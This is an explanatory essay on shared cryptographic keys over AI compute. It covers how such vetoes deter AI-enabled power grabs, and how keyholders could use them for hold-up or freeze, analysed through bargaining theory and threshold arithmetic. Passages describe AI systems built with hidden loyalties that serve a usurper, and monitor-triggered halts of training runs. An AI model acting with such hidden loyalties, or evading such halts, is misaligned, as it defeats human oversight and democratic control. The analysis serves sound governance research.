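# Vetoes over AI compute as bargaining leverage: how shared control can be turned into hostage-taking, and how to limit it

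## What is a key to AI compute, and how can withholding it become a threat?

Compute is the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers have proposed putting the largest concentrations of compute under shared control, to keep any one leader, firm or state from using AI to seize power. A large AI job could then start only after several independent parties, called keyholders, had consented, either legally or with a cryptographic key. But a keyholder can also withhold consent from a legitimate use and ask for something in return for giving it. As of December 2026 there is no public sign that any such arrangement governs the most capable AI systems, so the argument rests on proposals, theory and comparison with other institutions.

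### Why chips are the place for a lock

Training an AI model means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a body of data, and serving the finished model to users requires further operations every day. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold rise. Belfield expected that, if the trend held, a single training run would cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, so a regulator would have perhaps five to ten companies to watch.

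Compute is much easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are files, which nobody can call back once they leak. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why hardware is different. Frontier training needs thousands of chips in a building with a very large power supply, so outsiders can find it. The owner of a chip can shut a user out. Officials can count chips and work out roughly how much computation they perform. And very few firms can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Belfield compares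 this with nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each item on the international nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59.

That concentration matters for shared keys because the lock has to be built into the chip, and a handful of factories could do this for everyone. The control this gives is not permanent, because better algorithms lower the compute that a given ability requires each year, and developers may learn to split one training run across many smaller sites. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable systems will probably still need the most compute for as long as scaling keeps improving performance. If so, keys would constrain the strongest models of the day but gradually stop constraining older ones.

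### How a shared key would work

Sastry and colleagues describe multi-party control as a speculative idea that only extreme risks might justify. Several parties would share control of a "start switch" for large AI jobs. In rough outline, a developer would submit a workload, such as a training run of a stated size, for the keyholders to examine. Each keyholder who approves would add a digital signature, a number computed from the workload file and a secret key that only that keyholder has. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm who signed and that nobody had altered the file since. The chip itself would check the signatures and start processing only if it found every one the rule requires.

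Sastry and colleagues cite the precedent of permissive action links, which require more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon.

Keyholders cannot examine a training run without learning something about it, and the details may be trade secrets or matters of national security. Sastry and colleagues suggest carefully limiting what keyholders see. They also raise the possibility of using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, and call for more research on whether this could work here. Until it does, keyholders will sometimes have to choose between approving a run with only partial information and refusing it.

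A scheme's composition is its list of keyholders and the rule for which of them must agree. In the version Sastry and colleagues describe, all parties must sign, so every keyholder is a veto holder, able to block a use alone. Other designs require fewer approvals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports a proposal by James Petrie and colleagues for operating licences that need approval from either all or a majority of a fixed set of governments. The general form is a threshold, written k of n, which means that any k of the n keyholders can authorise a use.

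Petrie's licences also differ from a start switch because they can stop work already in progress. Sastry and colleagues discuss something similar called remote enforcement, in which a chip carries a signed certificate that a regulator renews from time to time, and the chip slows down or stops when the certificate expires. A keyholder can therefore halt a run by doing nothing, which is a considerably stronger bargaining position than being able to block a run that has not begun.

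### The power grab that keys would prevent

A power grab is the use of AI to take or keep political power illegitimately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of this danger. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Even dictators need soldiers to obey and officials to turn up for work, and if enough of them refuse, a coup fails. AI that outperforms human experts at weapons design, strategy and cyber offence could end that dependence. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company might build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. A few insiders might keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves and use them to overwhelm everybody else. Among other remedies, the report recommends spreading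 decisions about AI across several institutions. This could be done through contracts that let both an AI company and a government veto particularly dangerous projects, laws that require approval before certain developments, and international agreements like the wartime Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States each promised not to use atomic weapons without the other's consent.

These remedies rely mainly on contracts, law and treaties. A key in the chip would pursue the same goal by physical means, and would in effect give a few institutions the power of refusal that soldiers and clerks lose when machines take over their work. It would help only if it covered inference (running finished models) as well as training. A coup leader who already has a loyal model needs compute to run it, possibly in millions of copies, and a lock on new training runs would not stop that. Sastry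 and colleagues include the riskiest inference jobs in their proposal.

Davidson et al. concede that a powerful leader could strip away many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They put more hope in arrangements that no one can cancel alone, and in the possibility that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who will act only if they see an opening. Shared keys fit both hopes reasonably well, as long as the people who want to remove the lock don't also control its design.

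### Hold-up and freeze

The multi-party control that Sastry and colleagues propose would make it harder for a lone actor to do something reckless, but they warn that it could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. They point out that well-meant veto rights in other fields have blocked useful projects, including some that would have advanced the goals the veto rights were meant to serve.

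The power takes two forms. Suppose a host country wants to run a large model to find and repair software weaknesses in its hospitals and power stations, and assume for now that every keyholder must sign. Nobody seriously thinks the job is a step towards a coup.

In a hold-up, a keyholder withholds consent to a legitimate use in order to extract a concession. An allied government might agree that the use is sensible but refuse to sign until the host drops its steel tariff. An international body might delay its approval until the host pays more into its budget. A minority faction can do the same without holding a key. If the legislature is a keyholder and its rules require a two-thirds vote to consent, a party with 35% of the seats can block consent and offer its votes in exchange for a tax cut.

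In a freeze, by contrast, the keyholder withholds consent simply to stop a rival's legitimate use. The ally may have its own AI companies that are a year behind and would welcome the delay. Rivals of the host may win a majority on the international body's board and reject whatever the host submits. The minority faction may expect to win the next election and want the sitting government to have no success to show before then.

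The distinction affects what the host can do. In a hold-up, the keyholder wants the job to go ahead in exchange for something, so some concession will usually end the dispute. In a freeze, the keyholder wants the delay itself, so a concession has to be worth more to them than the delay, and the host may have none worth making. In both cases the chip detects only a missing signature, as it does when a keyholder refuses because they sincerely believe a coup is under way, which is the kind of refusal the system exists to permit.

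### An example with seven keys

Requiring every signature gives the most protection against misuse and also the most opportunities for extortion. Suppose instead that a country hosting large AI data centres divides control among seven keyholders:

- its executive
- its legislature
- a trustee whom a court appoints
- the AI developer
- two allied governments
- an international body

Any five can authorise a use. No government has adopted this composition. It is only a common example for testing arguments.

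Splitting the keys protects against a president who wants to use the chips for a power grab. With the support of the developer's chief executive, the president holds two keys and needs three more. Even after also intimidating the legislature and the trustee, the president is one key short. The remaining keys belong to parties abroad, mainly because the domestic police cannot arrest them.

The ally with the grievance about steel also has less power than before, because five of the seven keyholders are enough to approve a use and it now needs two partners to stop one. A blocking group is a set of keyholders whose joint refusal stops a use, and under a five-of-seven rule any three keyholders form one. The two allies and the international body could therefore halt a use that every institution in the host country supported. An absence has the same effect as a refusal. If the trustee's post is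 vacant while the legislature is dissolved for an election, only five keyholders remain, and each of them can block a use alone.

### What exists in 2026

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Ansari rates multi-party cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, and no prototype exists. Unsettled questions on Ansari's list include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. The last question is about the fallback, which is what the chips may do when the required consent is missing. The fallback largely determines how much a keyholder gains by staying silent.

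Signature checks would take up little of an AI chip. In a circuit design by Petrie that Ansari describes, each security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. The H100 already contains secret keys that Nvidia fuses in at manufacture, and it can prove to an outside computer that it is running approved firmware. But Nvidia built those features to protect cloud customers, and Ansari judges that making them withstand a state with physical access to the chips still requires research, although the gap is narrowing. The gap is serious here because a government attempting a power grab on its own soil would have that access. One proposed answer is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant processor that would enforce agreed rules on an AI chip,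 but it is also still at the research stage.

A further difficulty is that the locks could easily arrive after the AI systems they are meant to restrain. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, a related and more mature mechanism, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. On those figures, a programme that began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Davidson et al. wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips already in the world.

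Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would require an authority's approval before training and four include kill switches. Approval by an authority is different from approval by several independent keyholders, though, and the controls that already work tend to be held by one party. Cloud companies can suspend a customer's account, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because whoever holds the switch gains leverage over other states, and many of those states will not accept it. Researchers have suggested dividing control of the switch among several jurisdictions, but according to Ansari nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

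OpenAI has the closest thing to a working halt switch for frontier AI. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, sets out controls for research, internal use, and public release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes that system, which connects every research job that draws output from a model. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains how a halt works. Monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. A cache of earlier permissions causes the delay of up to 35 seconds,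 which OpenAI is working to shorten. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, every request fails until service returns.

A leading developer can already check permission for each request across all its frontier research, using software and no new chips. A scheme with several keyholders would need much the same check. OpenAI is the only keyholder in Control Room, so no ally or international body can use it to extract concessions from the company or to stop the company's own leaders.

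## When does refusing consent bring concessions?

Suppose an outside body held a second key to a system like OpenAI's Control Room, so that frontier training stopped whenever the body withheld approval. It could then ask the company for a concession before approving each job. How much it could get would depend mainly on how much a stoppage would hurt each side. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining since the 1970s, mostly between firms and their suppliers, and much of what they found applies to compute.

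### Money already spent

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to explain the problem. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day, and the other $4,000 just covers what the owner paid for it. But once the press is in place, the next-best customer nearby would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can claim that business is bad and push the price down almost to that level, because the owner still does better by accepting than by switching customers. The $2,000 difference is an appropriable quasi-rent, which is income an asset earns only while one particular partner cooperates. If there were no other customer nearby, the owner's only alternative would be to move the press elsewhere, where it would be worth $1,000 a day, and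 the publisher could take $3,000 a day.

The owner of a data centre is in a similar position. Before construction, the owner can walk away from a keyholder who demands too much and spend the money on something else. Afterwards the money can't be recovered, and the owner will accept any deal that beats leaving the chips idle. Selling the chips may not help much. Unlike a press, which any publisher can use, a chip with a built-in lock may need the same signatures under its next owner. A refusal could then cost the owner nearly the whole value of the cluster.

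A contract that obliges keyholders to approve every legitimate use is seldom enough protection. Williamson (2009) explains why in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture in economics. All complex contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee everything, and partners are tempted to exploit those gaps when something unexpected raises the stakes. Nobody could list in advance all the legitimate uses of a technology that changes every few months. An ally that wants a lower steel tariff can describe a compute job as risky and ask for more time to study it. Even a contract without gaps leaves some room for extortion because, as Klein and colleagues point out, the delay during a lawsuit can do enough damage to make the threat work.

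Firms often solve the problem by merging. A publisher that buys the press no longer has to bargain with its owner, and both Klein and colleagues and Williamson expect such mergers to become more common as equipment becomes more specialised. With shared keys, the data centre's owner would have to take over its keyholders, which would also remove the protection against a power grab. Firms can also stop dealing with a partner who cheats, but a host country can't drop a keyholder whose signature its chips require, although it can retaliate in other areas, such as trade.

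### How much can a keyholder take?

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives a way to calculate the likely result. Nash considers two people who could both gain from an agreement, and assumes that they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. They should then choose the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(x − a) × (y − b)

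Here x is what the owner of the compute gets under the agreement and a is what the owner gets without one. For the keyholder, y and b have the same meanings. If the two can pay each other in money, the product is largest when both gain equally from agreeing. When the use is worth V in total, the keyholder therefore gets

y = b + (V − a − b) / 2

which is its payoff without a deal plus half of whatever the deal adds.

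Suppose a cluster yields 100 if a single veto holder consents and nothing otherwise, and the veto holder loses nothing by refusing. Then V is 100, a and b are both zero, and each side gets 50.

Suppose the cluster cost 60 to build. This cost does not enter the formula, because the money is spent whether or not the two agree. The owner gets back only 50, so nobody who foresees this will build. A project worth 40 more than its cost never happens, which economists call underinvestment. If the two could make a binding agreement before construction, they would have only the 40 to divide. The owner would build, and the keyholder would get 20 instead of the 50 it can get once the money is spent.

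The equal split comes from Nash's assumption that bargainers are equally skilled, which real ones may not be. With these numbers, the owner breaks even when the keyholder extracts 40% of the value, so the investment would be worthwhile if the keyholder were a somewhat weaker bargainer and got less than that.

The owner's position improves a great deal if the chips can do something useful without the keyholder's consent. If this fallback is worth 80, an agreement adds only 20, and the keyholder gets half of that, or 10. Deciding what the fallback could safely include is a hard design problem.

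It also helps if the keyholder loses something by refusing, perhaps its own share of computing time whenever the cluster stops. With one keyholder, the keyholder's take is the owner's loss from a refusal minus the keyholder's own loss, divided by two. Suppose the keyholder loses 30 by refusing. With the fallback of 80 in place, the owner loses only 20, so the formula gives the keyholder minus 5. In practice it gets zero, because it can always sign without asking for anything. Without the fallback, the same penalty only reduces the keyholder's take from 50 to 35, so a penalty alone would have to be very large to end hold-ups.

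| Arrangement | Keyholders take | Owner keeps | Owner's profit after building costs of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One veto holder, no fallback | 50 | 50 | −10 |
| One veto holder, fallback worth 80 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| One veto holder who loses 30 by refusing, no fallback | 35 | 65 | 5 |
| One veto holder who loses 30 by refusing, fallback worth 80 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Four veto holders, no fallback | 80 | 20 | −40 |
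| Four veto holders, fallback worth 80 | 16 | 84 | 24 |

The last two rows assume that the owner and the four veto holders share equally in what an agreement adds. Each extra veto holder reduces the owner's share, so a cluster that costs 60 has to yield 120 to be worth building under one veto holder and 300 under four.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates the same effect with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon, and can expect only a third of the 240. That is 80, less than the 100 spent, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and the chef bargains only with the tycoon. The chef can then expect half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

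Their general model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds to the group over every order in which the group could assemble. They use the model to show that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset. They also find that outsiders who add nothing to an asset's value should have no control over it, if the parties can assign control by lottery. Taken literally, the second result would exclude the court's trustee and the international body from the seven-key example.

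But the model deals only with incentives to invest. It leaves out the risk that a sole owner might use the asset to take over the country, which is the reason for giving keys to outsiders. The rule against multiple vetoes holds when people invest in their own skills, as the chef does, but Hart and Moore note that it can fail when they invest in a physical asset. If two people build something together and only one owns it, the other has no reason to contribute. A data centre is a physical asset, so allies who help to pay for one might reasonably insist on a veto. Where a project needs most of a group but no particular member, Hart and Moore recommend majority voting, which is fairly close to a threshold rule.

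Frequent extortion would waste money and also weaken the protection against power grabs. Klein and colleagues expect people who fear a hold-up to pay for standby facilities and to choose less specialised equipment that doesn't lock them in. Similarly, a company that feared its keyholders could buy chips without locks, build in a country outside the scheme, or keep a reserve of older hardware. All of these would reduce the keyholders' leverage, but they would also give a would-be usurper somewhere to run a loyal model.

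### When the stoppage is the aim

In Nash's formula, a freeze means b is positive. Suppose stopping the host's cluster is worth 120 to the ally whose AI companies are a year behind. The host would have to pay more than 120 for consent worth 100 to it, so no payment can leave both better off.

A keyholder who merely likes the delay can still be persuaded to sign. If the stoppage were worth 60 to the ally, an agreement would still add 40, and the ally would sign for 80, leaving the host only 20. A disinterested keyholder could get only 50. There is no room for a deal once the ally gains as much from the stoppage as the host loses. Two states that value compute mainly for the lead it gives them over each other are close to that point, since each treats the other's gain as its own loss.

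Money is sometimes the wrong thing to offer an ally in return for consent. Suppose that sharing the finished model would reduce the host's gain from 100 to 60 but be worth 130 to the ally. The ally would then prefer consenting to keeping the work stopped. Having another use for the chips reduces the host's loss from a refusal but doesn't change the ally's mind. If the chips can do other work worth 80 while the ally refuses, the host loses 20 instead of 100, whatever the ally's motives.

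A comparison with war shows most clearly how a freeze differs from an ordinary dispute. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. Each can choose to fight, at a cost of $20 to both, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. More generally, because both sides lose something by fighting, there should always be a settlement they both prefer to war, as long as they don't enjoy gambling and can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon allows an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Presumably few states do, but a keyholder who gains 120 from a stoppage is in much the same position, because it benefits from refusing and loses nothing by it.

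### What makes a refusal believable

A threat works only if the other side expects the keyholder to carry it out. Strikers lose wages and armies lose soldiers, so their opponents can hope to outlast them. A keyholder loses almost nothing by withholding a signature, so the threat to do so is unusually easy to believe.

A penalty for refusing reduces the keyholder's leverage more than the table shows. Nash's formula assumes that the keyholder will refuse if the talks fail. But if refusing costs the keyholder 30 and the owner has offered nothing by the last day for signing, the keyholder does better by signing. An owner who expects the keyholder to sign anyway has no reason to pay even the 35 in the table.

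The keyholder can respond by giving up its freedom to sign. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling finds similar tactics in politics. A government's negotiators are hard to push into concessions if a law fixes their position and the legislature will not meet in time to change it. Leaders can also stir up public opinion until a concession would ruin them. The ally in the steel dispute could do this with one speech promising never to sign while the tariff stands.

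Some of the qualities that make a keyholder a good guard against a coup also make it easier to withhold consent in order to win concessions. A president would find it hard to win over a trustee with rigid instructions, and just as hard to talk that trustee out of an unreasonable demand. An ally beyond the reach of the host's police is safe from intimidation, but also from most other pressure. Keyholders would also review many jobs, and Schelling observes that a party in many negotiations at once can credibly refuse a concession in one by saying it would then have to make the same concession in the others.

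These commitments can easily go wrong. If the host has sworn never to trade tariffs for signatures and the ally has sworn never to sign without such a trade, neither can back down, and both lose a deal they wanted. Schelling compares this to two people whose final offers cross in the post. Private talks reduce the risk, because a leader can back down more easily when the public never heard the original demand.

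Delay usually favors the keyholder. Suppose the cluster would earn its 100 evenly over four years, after which newer chips make it worthless. Each month of waiting costs the owner about 2 and the keyholder nothing, so a six-month delay costs the owner 12.5. An owner who expects that delay would pay up to 12.5 to avoid it, even if sure that the keyholder will eventually sign.

Urgent work is even more exposed. Klein and colleagues note that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't, and suggest that this is because a newspaper can't wait for another printer the way a book can. Similarly, a job that repairs hospital software before an expected attack can't wait, while a training run that would be just as useful next spring can, as long as its owner can afford to leave the chips idle.

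A deadline also puts pressure on a keyholder that wants a concession, because its signature becomes worthless once the attack has happened. Both sides in a hold-up therefore have a reason to settle at the last moment, whereas the keyholder in a freeze can let the deadline pass.

### Why talks fail when both sides could gain

Nash assumes that bargainers know everything about each other. Fearon argues that rational states can fail to reach a deal they would both prefer when they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

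Suppose, for example, that signing would cause the ally's government some trouble at home, and that only the government knows whether the trouble amounts to 10 or 60. The host thinks the two are equally likely. The use is worth 100 to the host, so a deal is possible either way. The host can make one final offer. If it offers slightly more than 60, the ally always accepts and the host keeps about 40. If it offers slightly more than 10, the ally accepts only half the time, but the host then keeps about 90, for an average of 45. The host therefore does better on average with the low offer, even though it means the job doesn't run half the time.

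Asking the ally for the true figure would not help, because a government whose trouble was only 10 would also say 60. In Fearon's example from July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something that a less determined state would find too expensive or too dangerous. Mobilising troops qualifies, but it also makes war more likely. A keyholder could show that it is serious by blocking one or two jobs, which might have nothing wrong with them.

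Fearon's other explanation is that states can't always trust each other to keep a bargain, even when they know each other's motives perfectly. A host that promises an ally yearly payments for signing today may stop paying when the job is finished. An ally that accepts a lower tariff in exchange for renewing a licence can demand something else at the next renewal, and a host that expects this may refuse to pay at all. Licences that keyholders must keep renewing, like those in Petrie's proposal, would create this second problem at every renewal.

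The hardest case arises when the disputed use would change the balance of power. Fearon's model of preventive war shows why. Suppose two states contest a prize worth 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so owning the prize forever is worth 10. War would cost the declining state 1. Its chance of winning is 50% today but will be only 30% from next year on. Fighting now is therefore worth 4 to it (50% of 10, minus 1). If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, the rising state can offer as little as the declining state would get by fighting then, which is 2 (30% of 10, minus 1), or 1.8 when discounted by a year. That makes peace worth at most 2.8, so the declining state attacks, even though both states would prefer a peaceful division if they could enforce one.

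A keyholder might reason in the same way about a training run. Its key may be valuable today because the host needs foreign chips or partners, and the new model may help the host do without them. The keyholder would accept a fair share of the benefits if it could be sure of receiving them. Since it can't, it refuses, and from outside the refusal looks just like a freeze. But unlike the rival who gains 120 from the stoppage, this keyholder would consent if the host could credibly commit to sharing the benefits, for example by handing over part of them in advance.

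This kind of theory is better at explaining how bargaining can break down than at predicting when it will. Fearon acknowledges that private information and the lack of an enforcer are always present in world politics, while war is not. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If the same holds for shared keys, designers could make breakdowns rarer but could not predict which requests would fail.

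### Unanimity in a larger group

Private information makes agreement harder to reach when more parties have to consent. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each participant privately knows how much approval would benefit or harm them, and one participant's value gives no information about anyone else's. They prove that, under very mild further conditions, the chance of the group agreeing to a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. This happens even in one of their examples where everybody knows from the start that the proposal is worthwhile.

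Roughly speaking, everyone has a reason to exaggerate the harm to get more compensation, and in a large group a single exaggeration is unlikely to defeat the proposal. When everyone exaggerates, their claims add up to more than the proposal is worth.

A handful of states meets these assumptions only partly. The theorem describes what happens as the number of participants grows without limit, and gives no figure for four or seven. As a rough guide, if each keyholder independently accepts a reasonable offer 90% of the time, a group of four will all accept 66% of the time, a group of seven 48%, and a group of fifty less than 1%. On these numbers, requiring unanimity among a few states would block many reasonable offers, but not all of them.

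The assumption of private values fits reasonably well, since governments rarely reveal the least they would accept in return for signing, though allies know more about each other than strangers do. The assumption of independence fits less well, because two allies that fear the same rival, or whose companies compete with the same American developer, will tend to agree or refuse together. That could make agreement easier or harder, depending on what they want.

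More people may also have to agree than there are keys. Several factions in a legislature may each demand concessions, and an international body may need the approval of its largest members before it signs. Seven keyholders could therefore require twenty separate negotiations, and if each had a 90% chance of success, all twenty would succeed only 12% of the time.

Unanimity is the assumption that matters most, and the founders of a scheme can choose whether to require it. Under the five-of-seven rule, a host can do without the two keyholders who ask for the most. If each keyholder still accepts 90% of the time, at least five accept in 97% of cases, while all seven accept in 48%.

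## Can any set of keyholders block a power grab without being able to hold others hostage?

Under the five-of-seven rule, a host with a legitimate job can run it without approval from the two keyholders who demand the most. Because the chip checks only signatures, a president planning a coup can also proceed without approval from the two most honest keyholders.

No set of keyholders can block a power grab without also being able to hold others hostage, because any group that can stop a power grab can also stop a job that repairs hospital software. A scheme's founders can decide how many keyholders, and which ones, it takes to authorise or block a use, but they can't make both authorising and blocking hard without adding more keyholders.

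### The arithmetic of a threshold

Under a k-of-n rule, k conspirators are enough to authorise a power grab. To block a use, enough keyholders must refuse to leave fewer than k willing to sign, which takes n − k + 1 of them. The two numbers always have the same sum:

k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

With seven keyholders, the number needed to carry out a power grab and the number needed to block a decision add up to eight. If five of the seven must approve, a grab takes five conspirators and a block takes three refusals. If six must approve, a grab takes six and a block takes two. Founders who want both numbers to be five need nine keyholders.

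Thresholds of half or less create another problem. Under a three-of-seven rule, one group of three could authorise a job while a second group of three authorised another job meant to undo it. *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008) describes such a rule as having too many winning groups, meaning groups that can authorise. A rule can also have too few, so that some groups can block a use but not authorise one. Four of seven avoids both problems, because any group large enough to block a use is also large enough to authorise one, and no two separate groups can both authorise. Seven keyholders can form 128 groups, counting the empty one. Of these, 70 can block but not authorise under five of seven, 112 under six of seven, and 126 under unanimity.

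### The same limit under any rule

The limit still applies if some keyholders have more votes than others, or if they are sorted into chambers. It applies to any rule that approves or rejects a use based on who signs, as long as an extra signature never turns a yes into a no. Suppose the keyholders are divided into any two groups, A and B, and everyone in A refuses while everyone in B signs. If the chips run, B can authorise a use without A. If they stop, A can block it, since B has no more signatures to give. So whenever A cannot block, B can authorise.

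Mathematicians call such rules simple games. *The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) pairs each game with a dual, in which a group wins exactly when the players outside it would lose the original game. The groups that win in the dual are the ones that can block in the original. Founders who decide which groups can authorise an action therefore also decide which groups can block it.

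*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) notes that if a player has no veto, some group must be able to win without that player. In the seven-key example, founders can therefore deny the international body a veto only if they trust the other six keyholders not to seize power together. To deny every pair of keyholders a veto, they have to trust all 21 possible groups of five, including the one made up of the four keyholders in the host country and whichever ally is friendlier to the president.

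Suppose the founders instead require signatures from three of the four host-country keyholders and two of the three foreign ones. Any use still needs five signatures, but two foreign keyholders can now block it, whereas blocking would take three keyholders if any five of the seven could approve. Valentiner and Volić give the general result that either chamber can block when a rule requires both to approve.

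Overrides are subject to the same limit. If a court needs only three keyholders' signatures to override a veto and authorise a use, the court and those three keyholders are an authorising group, and a usurper needs to control only them.

However, the proof concerns what groups could do, and they might not do all of it. Three keyholders who distrust one another might all refuse to support a coup but never agree on what ransom to demand to run a hospital's computing job. Founders can look for blocking groups like that. The proof also assumes that all uses are treated alike and that a refusal stops the chips completely, but a scheme could change either rule.

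### Seven keyholders in numbers

Suppose a would-be usurper has a 10% chance of capturing any given keyholder, who will then sign whatever the usurper wants. Suppose also that each keyholder has a 10% chance of obstructing a given legitimate use, through either a hold-up or a freeze, and that all these chances are independent. Nobody has measured either figure, and the 10% is only meant to show how the threshold matters.

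Under a five-of-seven rule, a power grab succeeds if the usurper captures five, six or seven keyholders. There are 21 ways to choose five keyholders from seven, so the chance of capturing exactly five is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9², or 0.01701%. The chance of capturing exactly six is 0.00063%, and of capturing all seven 0.00001%, for a total of about 0.018%. The other results are calculated the same way.

| Threshold | Captures needed for a grab | Refusals needed to block | Chance that a grab succeeds | Chance that a legitimate use is blocked |
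|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.00001% | 52% |

Requiring five signatures instead of four makes a power grab about 15 times less likely and blocks roughly one more legitimate use in every 43. Requiring seven instead of six removes a danger of about one in 156,000, but blocks more than a third of all legitimate uses.

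The chance of a blocked use applies to each request. If a host submits 20 jobs a year and each keyholder's attitude varies independently from job to job, the chance that at least one is blocked is 41% under five of seven and 5% under four of seven. Captured keyholders may also refuse legitimate uses, for example to keep a rival institution from using AI to investigate the usurper's plot. If they always did this, each keyholder would have a 19% chance of refusing, and the chance that a given request is blocked under five of seven would rise from 2.6% to 13%.

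More keyholders would reduce both dangers. With 13 independent keyholders and a threshold of nine, a power grab would have a 0.00005% chance of succeeding and a legitimate use would have a 0.65% chance of being blocked, both lower than with a threshold of five out of seven. But it might be hard to find 13 institutions that are independent of each other.

### When keyholders fall or refuse together

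The seven keyholders in the example are not independent either. The executive, the legislature, the trustee and the developer are all in the host country, where one purge might capture all four. The two allies and the international body may share a grievance against the host.

Suppose, then, that the usurper has a 10% chance of gaining control of the four host-country keyholders as a group, while its chances with each foreign keyholder stay independent. Separately, suppose the three foreign keyholders have a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate use as a group, while the host-country keyholders decide independently.

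| Threshold | Grab, all independent | Grab, host country falls together | Blocked use, all independent | Blocked use, foreign keyholders refuse together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 10% | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.28% | 15% | 14.7% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 52% | 41% |

Although each keyholder is as trustworthy as before, a power grab is now about 150 times more likely to succeed under a five-of-seven rule. A four-of-seven rule offers almost no protection, because a usurper who takes control of the host country gets all four signatures needed. Blocked uses become about four times as likely under five of seven. They become rarer under unanimity, because the same number of refusals blocks fewer jobs when several fall on the same job.

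The two-chamber rule protects better against a usurper in these conditions. Someone who has captured the whole host country still needs two of the three foreign keyholders, so the chance of a grab is 0.28%, about a tenth of the chance under the five-of-seven rule. But shared grievances among the foreign keyholders block 14.7% of legitimate uses instead of 10.3%.

A single technical flaw can compromise keyholders who have nothing else in common. If all seven store their keys on the same model of device, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it and extracts every key, then a power grab has at least a 1% chance of success, however many keys it requires. When all seven keys are required, that is 100,000 times the chance if the keyholders were independent.

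### A lost key is also a veto

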